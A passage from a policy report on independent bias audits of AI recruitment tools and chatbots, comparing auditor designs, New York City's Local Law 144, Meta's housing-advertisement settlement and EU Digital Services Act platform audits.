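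Almost three in ten readings under Gujarat's old scheme were false, although its rules compare well with those in the table. It had a three-year limit, much tighter than the ten years in the Digital Services Act, and required auditors to have degrees in particular subjects. Independence criteria exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors still want to be hired again.

### Four designs for an auditing body

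Governments could organise bias audits in at least four ways. The ratings below are judgements, because nobody has compared these designs for AI.

| Design | Cost | Expertise | Risk of capture | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited private firms | Companies pay; little public money | Grows with demand; firms can specialise | High, because a client can switch to a more lenient firm | Fast once enough firms exist |
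| Public pool that assigns auditors | A levy on companies, including re-checks | The same firms, if the pool matches them to the right systems | Lower, because the client cannot drop the auditor | Queues where few firms qualify |
| State auditor | Taxpayers, unless companies reimburse it | Hard to recruit at public-sector pay | Little pressure from clients, more from politicians | Slow to build |
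| Oversight board over private auditors | A modest staff on top of the audit fees | Needs people able to judge other auditors' work | Medium; the board can punish leniency, but clients still pay | Slow to create, but does not delay individual audits |

The EU currently relies on accredited private firms to assess the few systems that need outside assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to strengthen this model. The paper covers the safety and security of the most advanced AI developers, not discrimination, but the conflict of interest is the same. It recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, that contracts use standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable firm, and that people moving between the AI industry and audit firms observe a cooling-off period. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that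 make auditors less dependent on their clients, which suggests that the other measures may not be enough.

As in the Gujarat experiment, companies would pay a fixed levy into a fund, and a public pool would assign each one a qualified auditor at random. Auditing 1,000 recruitment tools a year, at 72 hours each and €150 an hour, would cost €10.8 million. Fully repeating one in five audits would add about €2.2 million, bringing the levy to roughly €13,000 per tool before administration costs. With the largely automated audit, which took 18 hours, the levy would be about €3,200. A flat levy would burden small providers most, so the fund might scale it by turnover.

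An auditor who needs time to understand a complicated product should keep the assignment for more than one audit. Duflo and colleagues make this point about company accounts, where learning a client's books is expensive. Two or three years with the same auditor might be a sensible compromise for a chatbot that the provider updates often.

A state auditor has no clients to please and can have legal powers that no contract would give. Britain's data protection regulator has audited recruitment software, which shows that a public body can do this work. But governments also buy and use AI, so a state auditor may have to criticise the ministry that funds it. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone will have the technical expertise, capacity and agility to audit AI, and the small size of the AI Office's evaluation unit gives some support to that doubt.

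The model for an oversight board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit corporation created in the United States by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke accreditation and whose standards would take effect only once the government approved them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, surveyed audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and also favoured an oversight board. It argued that audits are unlikely to hold AI developers to account without careful design of the institutions around them. Such a board would still leave companies to choose their own auditors. When Congress debated the 2002 law, three former heads of the American securities regulator testified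 in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

The Gujarat system in effect combined a pool with an overseer who re-checked the work. That combination has the best evidence, though it comes from one experiment in another field. The EU could try it on a small scale without new legislation. Where the AI Office arranges the assessment of a high-risk system, the Commission appears to choose the notified body. The Commission could draw one at random from those with the right codes and ask another to repeat part of the bias test. Recruitment tools are outside that procedure, but employers that use the same tool could jointly appoint an auditor.

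### Law, statistics and the people affected

Article 31 requires notified bodies to have legal staff but does not mention discrimination law. A statistician who does not know that law might report every gap between groups as illegal, while a discrimination lawyer might not notice that a test was too small to support a conclusion.

Few firms employ technical experts, specialists in equality law and people who know how recruiters work. The European Commission's rules for platform audits allow several organisations to share an audit, and expressly mention cases that need an understanding of algorithms or of risks to fundamental rights. Every organisation must be independent, but they can meet the competence requirements jointly, and the report must state who was responsible for which part. A bias audit could be shared in the same way, with a technical firm running the tests and a specialist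 in equality law interpreting the results.

Without a recognised qualification to rely on, an employer or public pool should ask auditors for evidence of their competence, such as a past report with its raw counts, results from auditing a system with a planted bias, and the names of the people who will do the work. Auditors should also disclose all income from the provider and its group over the past few years.

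People from the groups at risk can improve an audit most when the auditor is deciding what to test. Disabled applicants may know that a tool asks about gaps in employment, or that a timed chat is hard to use with a screen reader. An auditor who works only from statistics may miss such problems, because small groups can be left out of the calculations. New York's rule, for example, lets auditors calculate impact ratios without any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, provided they justify the exclusion and publish the category's numbers. Auditors could use invented CVs or interviews to test how a tool treats these groups.

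The auditor should pay these participants for their time and record which of their suggestions it rejected and why. A campaign group that is suing the provider can still propose tests but should not help decide the result. The same independence criteria should apply to everyone who votes on the conclusion.

### Auditors who rely on the company's models or logs

An auditor with no financial ties to the provider may still depend on its technology. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026), a paper about AI agents, grades independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. They cover who controls and pays the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components (such as a language model) with the audited system, and whether the provider could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade counts, so a regulator's auditor gets 0 for using the provider's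 own model to examine records that the provider's system wrote about itself.

An auditor who uses AI to score free text may miss bias if the scoring model is related to the one being audited. For example, if the recruitment chatbot describes Turkish applicants a little less warmly than others, a model from the same family used to rate the summaries for warmth may have the same bias and fail to detect the difference. If each system misses a fault with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1, that is 1 per cent if the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), about 5 per cent at *ρ* = 0.44 and 10 per cent if they are perfectly correlated (*ρ* = 1).

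Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the last value from an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. The effective number of votes is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), which gives 2 for nine judges when *ρ* is 0.44. Buying a model from another company therefore helps less than one might expect, and adding more models from the same family hardly helps. The judges rated generated text rather than conducting audits, so the figure is only indicative.

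In a bias audit, the auditor can count how many CVs from each set reach the shortlist without using an AI judge. If the auditor needs a model to score summaries, people who cannot see the names should also rate a sample of them, and the auditor should report how often their ratings differed from the model's.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it does not require a way to detect tampering with those records. A provider could delete a week of unfavourable rankings before the auditor arrives. An auditor who submits invented CVs produces the evidence directly and does not need the provider's logs for those tests. For real applicants, the auditor can compare the provider's logs with the employer's records, or ask the provider to deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a third party so that later changes can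 be detected. Even an unaltered log may be incomplete, so it should state which period and applicants it covers.

The argument is persuasive, but its numbers come from a model that rests on values the researchers assumed. In the paper's model, an in-house team with independent tools and tamper-proof records finds and reports at least 52 per cent of the faults of each type, while an outside firm that uses the company's model family does so for only 9 per cent of most types. One assumption is that an outside auditor paid by the company reports 90 per cent of the faults it catches. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the plants reported only about a third as many violations as the re-checkers found. The comparison is rough, since many of those auditors may never have taken the readings, but it suggests that the paper's model understates the effect of money.

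Ghanem and Al-Bander also give the notified-body procedure in Article 43 their top grade for control, which they reserve for auditors appointed and paid by a third party. A provider normally chooses and pays its own notified body, so the next grade down seems more accurate. Ghanem and Al-Bander are right that New York's definition covers only personal and financial ties. Any of the three laws could require disclosure of shared models and the origin of the logs with a small change.

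### Liability and legal protection

An auditor can do harm by wrongly clearing a biased system or wrongly condemning a fair one, but is more likely to be sued for condemning a fair one. A provider that loses sales because of a critical report knows about it and can afford to sue, whereas applicants rejected by a wrongly cleared chatbot will rarely learn that an audit took place. Without special rules, a cautious auditor will therefore tend to favour the provider.

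Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours that protect good-faith auditors and researchers from legal action if they follow established practices, without leaving a gap in liability. For bias audits, this could mean that a provider cannot sue over a critical finding if the auditor used a documented method and gave the provider a chance to correct factual errors. The auditor would remain liable for invented results and gross carelessness. The protection should also cover the auditor's contract, because a provider can punish an auditor just as effectively by ending access halfway through the audit.

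Article 31 requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability. Neither the criteria in Article 37(3) nor New York's rule mentions insurance. Compulsory insurance gives victims a better chance of compensation, and insurers can help supervise auditors by raising premiums after bad audits. But the requirement also raises costs for universities and small specialists, who are among the most capable bias auditors, so a public pool might insure its members collectively.

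### What an audit should make public

Publication lets outsiders judge the auditor as well as the system. The AI Act provides for little publication, since Article 31 binds the staff of notified bodies to professional secrecy, except toward the authorities that supervise them. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must publish their audit reports, and the European Commission wants the contract with the auditor attached. New York requires employers to post a summary with the date of the latest audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and impact ratios for each group. These items are listed in DCWP's rule, which its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* dates to July 2023. The list does not include the auditor's name or fee.

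Some secrecy is legitimate because a full report may contain personal data, trade secrets or the exact test cases, which a provider could use to train its chatbot to pass the next audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest a redacted version for the public and a complete one for the company's board and executives, and in some cases for regulators. For a bias audit, the public version could safely include the number of CVs, the selection rates and their confidence intervals. It should also name the auditor and whoever chose and paid it.

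A company can still commission several audits and publish the one it likes. Suppose a biased chatbot has a 30 per cent chance of passing a small test. If five auditors each run such a test independently, the chance that the chatbot passes at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. The AI Act limits this practice for notified bodies, because the provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another one. Voluntary audits have no such rule. To close this gap, auditors could be required to enter each audit in a public register before testing begins, with the chosen measure and sample size. An employer who saw four entries without a published result would then have reason not to rely on the fifth.

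## What have compulsory bias audits in the United States shown?

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, but employers have published few of them and the city has barely enforced the requirement. A court settlement with Meta over housing advertisements achieved more. It required the company to build a new ad delivery system and meet numerical targets, and an outside firm regularly checked the results. In New York, using a covered tool makes an audit compulsory even if nobody suspects bias, whereas Meta had to accept outside checks because a federal investigation had led to a lawsuit.

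### Which hiring tools New York covers

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, recommendation or ranking, that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in screening applicants or candidates for promotion. Under the city's rule, an output counts as doing so when the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

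An employer might combine a chatbot's score with an interview and a work sample. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 40 per cent and the other two for 30 per cent each, but not if the score counts for 30 per cent and the others for 35 per cent each, even though the software and its biases are the same. Neither the vendor nor an applicant can tell from the product alone which employers need an audit.

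The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also excludes software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. An algorithm that decides who sees a job advertisement, like the one Global Witness tested on Facebook, would presumably fall outside the law for the same reason.

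### What the auditor calculates

The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women and white men. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. The law does not require the auditor to examine age, disability or religion.

If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a larger gap among the top scorers. For example, two groups of equal size might have scores that follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54 per cent of the higher-scoring group and 46 per cent of the lower-scoring group would score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviewed only the top 5 per cent of all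 applicants, it would select about 6 per cent of the higher-scoring group and 4 per cent of the lower-scoring group, a ratio of 0.66.

The ratios can also mislead when groups are small. In one of the city's own examples, 12 of 16 Hispanic men and 10 of 20 Black men score above the median. The ratio is 0.67, well below four-fifths, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Employers must publish the number of applicants, so a statistician could run a significance test, but the rule does not require the auditor to report one.

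Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants and may use test data only if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. They may not infer anyone's race or sex, so they leave out applicants who have not stated theirs and report how many there were. Several employers can pool their records and rely on one audit, even if they hire for different kinds of job. Pooling produces larger samples, but the average can hide a poor ratio at an employer that contributes few of the applicants.

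The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool after a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a published ratio may help someone sue. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How many employers published an audit?

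*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the most systematic early search for these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites for audit reports and notices to applicants, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked the findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
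|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Some employers that used the same vendor had posted the same report, so the 18 reports included only 13 different ones. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample is weak evidence about, for example, warehouse or restaurant jobs. The researchers also deliberately included employers already known to have published audits in the list they sampled from, so the 5 per cent may overstate how common publication was.

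*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) gives a different figure, 19, for the number of audits published in the law's first six months. The Cornell team also found 19 audits in a pilot search a month after enforcement began, but five came from software vendors, which the law does not cover. Neither count comes from a defined sample of employers, so 18 out of 391 is the better measure of how often employers published audits.

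The missing reports do not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish an employer that has no duty from one that ignores it, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply.

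The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and several had clients who had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. The reports also omitted a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous people, because the groups were too small.

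Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine for using one unaudited tool is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. Employers with bad results are the least likely to publish them, so the published reports cannot show how biased New York's hiring tools are.

### The State Comptroller's review

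In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know an employer has used, so better call routing would not solve the underlying problem.

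DCWP had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help assessing possible violations. The Comptroller did not establish that all 17 were violations, but the difference suggests that when DCWP found no problem, this was weak evidence that a company had complied.

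DCWP agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described stricter enforcement as a possibility. The audit requirement had not changed. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) orders only a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees.

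Other states have so far not adopted New York's audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI for covered decisions. Connecticut modelled part of its new law on New York's but chose notices instead of audits. From October 2027, its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test voluntarily.

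### Does the law reach a general chatbot?

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that asks a general chatbot to rank applicants and interviews only the top five probably needs an audit, because a ranking is a simplified output and the employer relies on nothing else. The law does not require the vendor to have designed the tool for recruitment. Hilliard (2025) also argues in *Does NYC Local Law 144 apply to agentic AI HR systems?* that the law can apply to tools built on large language models, although she was writing for Holistic AI, which sells bias audits.

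The rule covers techniques in which a computer sets parameters to improve a prediction or classification, and it gives an estimate of how well a candidate fits a job as an example of a prediction. This makes it hard for an employer to argue that a chatbot producing such estimates falls outside the rule because developers train language models mainly to produce text. The city also widened this part of the definition before adopting the final rule.

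Summaries are harder to classify. The rule excludes tools that only transcribe or translate text but does not mention summaries. A neutral list of an applicant's previous jobs is probably not a simplified output. A summary that calls the applicant an "excellent" match might count as a recommendation, but the law would still not apply if the recruiter gave more weight to an interview. A chatbot's wording could therefore influence a decision, as in the CV experiment by Zollo and colleagues, without making an audit compulsory.

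Even when the law applies, its audit procedure is poorly suited to a general chatbot. Recruiters may have typed their questions differently each time and kept no record of who was rejected, which would leave no usable historical data. The auditor could test invented CVs instead, but the result would depend on how the instructions to the chatbot were worded. The law also requires a new audit once a year, but a provider may replace the underlying model several times between audits.

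### Meta's housing advertisements

The Meta case concerned an algorithm that chose who saw housing advertisements, not a generative system. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, after the federal housing department had investigated the company and charged it with discrimination. The government alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to determine who received the advertisements, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. A court approved a settlement within a week. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Act at the time, and stopped using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's chosen audience.

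Meta also had to build a "Variance Reduction System" for all housing advertisements on its platforms. The system compares the people eligible to see an advertisement, given the advertiser's choices, with those who actually see it, and reduces the difference. If women make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience but 42 per cent of those who see the advertisement, the variance for sex is 8 per cent. Under the settlement, variance is measured separately for sex and for estimated race or ethnicity.

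Meta does not store its users' race, so to measure differences between racial groups it estimates race from surnames and postal areas, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability is at least 50 per cent, then adds random noise to the group totals to protect privacy. The results depend on the quality of the estimates. New York's rule for hiring tools prohibits this kind of inference.

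In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that it and Meta had agreed on targets and on an independent reviewer, Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta had proposed. Meta had to give Guidehouse any information needed to verify compliance, and the court could settle disputes over access. The targets specify what share of advertisements must stay within a variance of 10 per cent, and what share within 5 per cent.

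The fifth report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers May to August 2024, the latest period on the Justice Department's case page, which it last updated in January 2025. Meta met every target:

| Characteristic and maximum variance | 300 or more views: target | 300 or more views: result | Over 1,000 views: target | Over 1,000 views: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
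| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

About one in seven advertisements with over 1,000 views still had a racial variance above 10 per cent, and the targets do not limit how large the variance of those advertisements can be. The targets also use the eligible audience as the benchmark for fairness. If an advertiser's choices produced an eligible audience that was 80 per cent white, an actual audience with the same share would count as having no racial variance.

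Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, which shows that Meta applied the formula correctly. The match does not necessarily show that Meta's data were right, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied. To check the earlier steps, Guidehouse created synthetic users and tested Meta's sampling and race estimates on them. It found that the results were sensitive to the 50 per cent threshold for assigning race, but accepted the threshold as consistent with academic and regulatory practice. It also found that Meta had sometimes sampled too few users and left some views out of the count. Meta would still have met every target without these faults, because it had exceeded each one by more than their largest possible combined effect.

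Court oversight under the settlement ran until 27 June 2026. The published results cover less than two years of that period, so they cannot show whether Meta continued to meet the targets.

### Comparing the two cases

| | New York's hiring law | Meta settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use of a covered tool | A federal investigation and lawsuit |
| Coverage | Potentially thousands of employers, which decide whether their tools qualify | All housing advertisements on one company's platforms |
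| Measurement | Impact ratios once a year, with no required minimum | Variance against fixed targets, reviewed every four months |
| Sanctions | Up to $1,500 a day for an unaudited tool; none for a bad result | One penalty of $115,054, then court supervision of the targets |
| Effect on outcomes | Unknown | Delivery met the targets; effect on who found housing unknown |

Unlike New York employers, Meta could not decide for itself whether its settlement applied, and it had to change its system as well as measure it. An employer in New York can meet the law's requirements by publishing a ratio of 0.5 every year, although it may then face a discrimination claim under other laws. The size of the fines does not explain the different results, since at $1,500 a day New York could collect as much from one employer in about eleven weeks as the federal government collected from Meta.

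Meta's settlement looks better in this comparison partly because the task was easier. The Justice Department dealt with one company that already recorded who saw each advertisement, whereas New York has to supervise many employers with incomplete records. A settlement also helps only after somebody has found evidence and a public authority has acted on it, and it does not cover other companies' systems. New York's law could require audits of biased tools that nobody yet suspects if it defined the tools it covers by what they do rather than by how much weight employers say they give them.

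The AI Office could copy the settlement when it accepts commitments from a company under Article 75b of the AI Act. It could require the provider of a recruitment tool to reach a minimum impact ratio by a set date and to let an outside reviewer check the results, preferably one the provider did not propose.

### American proposals in 2026

American politicians proposed several systems of outside AI assessment in 2026, but none of the four main bills discussed here is specifically about discrimination. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a federal draft under which licensed "independent verification organizations" would audit developers of the most advanced models, focusing on catastrophic risk. Illinois's legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that also requires independent audits of large model developers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Fathom's *Independent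 Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the federal draft with proposals by Anthropic and OpenAI, which also concentrate on dangerous models. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are broader. In June, their sponsors announced that they would amend the two bills to work together and set standards for third-party assessments of AI systems and models, as MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports. Such standards could also apply to bias auditors, but they would not by themselves require any employer to hire one.

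## What have audits of platforms, medical devices and company accounts shown?

Compulsory audits of platforms, medical devices and company accounts have worked best where auditors could check reliable records against a precise duty. They have missed serious faults where the audited company controlled the evidence. One large platform also replaced a critical auditor with a more cautious one. Platform audits most resemble a bias audit of a chatbot, because both examine software for which no technical standard defines acceptable behaviour.

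| | Large online platforms | Medical devices | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and designation by the Commission | Plan to sell any but the simplest devices | Stock-market listing or, in many countries, size |
| Who appoints the auditor | The platform | The manufacturer | Shareholders in the EU; a committee of the board in the United States |
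| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the Digital Services Act and voluntary codes | Quality system, technical documentation and sometimes samples | Whether the accounts follow accounting standards |
| Who supervises the auditor | No dedicated body | The national authority that designated it | A public oversight body |
| Best-known failure | X's change of auditor | PIP breast implants | Enron and Wirecard |

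### How the platform audits work

Very large platforms and search engines must be audited every year, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. The platform chooses the auditor. It also pays for the work, as Google (2025) notes in its response to its own audit.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the auditor to check all the platform's duties under one chapter of the Act, from handling complaints to assessing systemic risks, as well as any voluntary code the platform has signed. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that under Delegated Regulation 2024/436, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute certainty. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to respond, and may reject a recommendation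 if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

The regulation does not define what compliance looks like for each duty. During the consultation, large accounting firms objected that if auditors wrote their own criteria, nobody could compare their reports. The Act also does not create a body to license or inspect the auditors. The Commission receives their reports, but its fines apply to platforms, not auditors.

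Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* that three accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. EY audited ten services, Deloitte four and KPMG three. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired the bias-audit firm Holistic AI. Zornetta points out that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

### What the auditors concluded

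KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of reports, published at the end of 2024 and 2025. KPMG was one of the auditors, so it has an interest in the findings. A second count, Zornetta's table of the first round, covers 1,305 conclusions. The percentages below exclude conclusions the auditors withheld.

| Count | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative |
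|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, 2024 reports | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Zornetta, 2024 reports | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| KPMG, 2025 reports | 79% | 15% | 6% |

The two counts of negative conclusions in the 2024 reports differ by a factor of more than three. For TikTok, for example, Zornetta records none, whereas *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports several. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the reports had no table of results for each duty, so readers had to classify the auditors' wording.

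In Zornetta's table, auditors withheld 110 conclusions, or about 8 per cent. In 53 cases the Commission was investigating the platform. In the other 57 the auditor lacked evidence, mostly at Booking.com and the fashion retailer Zalando.

The overall opinions look far worse. In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion and two received none. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive one, while Snapchat's was positive with comments. This is largely because a negative conclusion on one duty makes the overall opinion negative. The average service in Zornetta's table had about 69 applicable duties. If each had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, almost 99 per cent of services would fail overall. When nearly every company fails, a negative opinion puts little pressure on any one of them. A bias audit covering dozens of groups and measures would have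 the same problem under this rule.

Auditors were most effective when a duty was precise. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the company's internal data, got different figures from those in its public transparency report, and concluded that Zalando had published incorrect information. In 2025, platforms most often failed in their duty to tell people promptly what they had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this duty in 43 per cent of reports.

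Only 5 per cent of conclusions on the duty to identify and assess systemic risks were negative, while 45 per cent were positive with comments and 18 per cent were withheld. Auditors can see from the records that a notice was late, but they have no agreed test of whether a risk assessment was good enough. That difference probably explains the low share of negative conclusions, rather than platforms being much better at analysing risks to society than at sending notices.

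Solarova and colleagues found that auditors also tested the same duty in different ways. For example, platforms must let users change how the software selects content. At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. At Facebook and Instagram, EY reported checking that the option existed and was easy to find. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommendation software during the year. Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted such limits tended to reach negative conclusions, while claims without published evidence passed. EY, for instance, said it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube could tell minors from adults, but published no accuracy figure. Platforms therefore have a reason to prefer less candid auditors.

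DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports a similar problem with platforms' duty to let influencers declare paid content. All eight platforms it compared passed, although their auditors had apparently interpreted the duty in different ways.

### What the audits covered on discrimination and generative AI

The audits cover discrimination mainly under platforms' duty to assess systemic risks, which include negative effects on fundamental rights. Albert reviewed how all 19 first-round reports handled this duty and found that auditors largely confined themselves to procedure, checking whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Global Witness found that Facebook's algorithm showed mechanics' jobs almost entirely to men. An auditor who checked only procedure could miss this and still confirm that Facebook had a process for identifying discrimination. But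 EY reached no conclusion on this duty for Facebook or Instagram in 2024, because the Commission was investigating both.

Another rule bans platforms from targeting advertisements through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. According to Solarova and colleagues, EY accepted that YouTube offers advertisers only approved targeting options and that Meta's contracts make advertisers responsible for the data they use. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords. None of these checks would reveal whether the software reached the same groups through proxies, such as the videos people watch. Solarova and colleagues propose testing for this by creating simulated users, varying their behaviour and recording what the platform shows them. This is similar to the counterfactual test of a recruitment chatbot.

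The 2025 audits also covered a voluntary code on illegal hate speech for the first time. YouTube received a negative opinion, but it was tied to the general rules on handling users' reports of illegal content. The opinion does not show how much hate speech YouTube carried or whom that speech targeted.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that platforms now routinely cover generative AI in their own risk assessments. Google added the risks that people use AI when thinking about suicide and that they form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes intimate fake images cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem with content made elsewhere, although it was under investigation over images generated by its own chatbot, Grok. AliExpress reported that AI had made fake reviews harder to detect.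 None of Scott and Jahangir's examples concerns discrimination.

ChatGPT is set to be the first widely used chatbot to undergo a compulsory audit. In August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large search engine, a status that requires yearly independent audits, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users in the EU and has until the end of December to comply, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. The Commission designated the first platforms in April 2023, and they published their audits 19 months later. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in early 2028.

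Search engines have fewer duties than social networks (34 for Google Search and 66 for Facebook in Zornetta's table), but they must also assess systemic risks arising from how people use the service. Recruiters who paste CVs into ChatGPT are using the service, so OpenAI arguably has to consider discrimination in hiring, though it could reply that ranking uploaded documents is not a search. If the auditor follows the practice of the first two audit rounds, it will check how OpenAI reached its conclusion but will not test ChatGPT's rankings.

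### How X replaced a critical auditor

FTI was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on a platform's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert reports that FTI found X had not properly analysed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have assessed the risks from data separately, but did not produce the document. Its policy was to leave borderline posts online but show them to fewer people. X presented this purely as a safeguard, although it could also cause harm.

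X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. For the second round, it hired the accounting firm BDO. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms that advises auditors, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on any duty the Commission is investigating. BDO followed this advice, and the conclusions it reached were all positive or positive with comments. In Zornetta's table, X accounted for 9 of the 39 negative conclusions in 2024, so some of the improvement between the two rounds reflects a change of auditor.

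The association argues for silence because the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Whatever the motive, the practice leaves matters unaudited where someone already has grounds for suspicion. Auditors also apply it inconsistently. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, while EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion.

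The European Commission has continued without the auditors' help. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) provisionally concludes that Meta did not adequately assess the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission says this risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments.

A strict auditor can also be wrong. FTI found that X gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires, although the Commission had already reached the preliminary view that it did not. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting that access.

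FTI has also challenged Pornhub, which refuses to verify all visitors' ages, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected the argument and in 2026 found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI remained Pornhub's auditor, but Pornhub did not change its policy.

### The PIP breast implants

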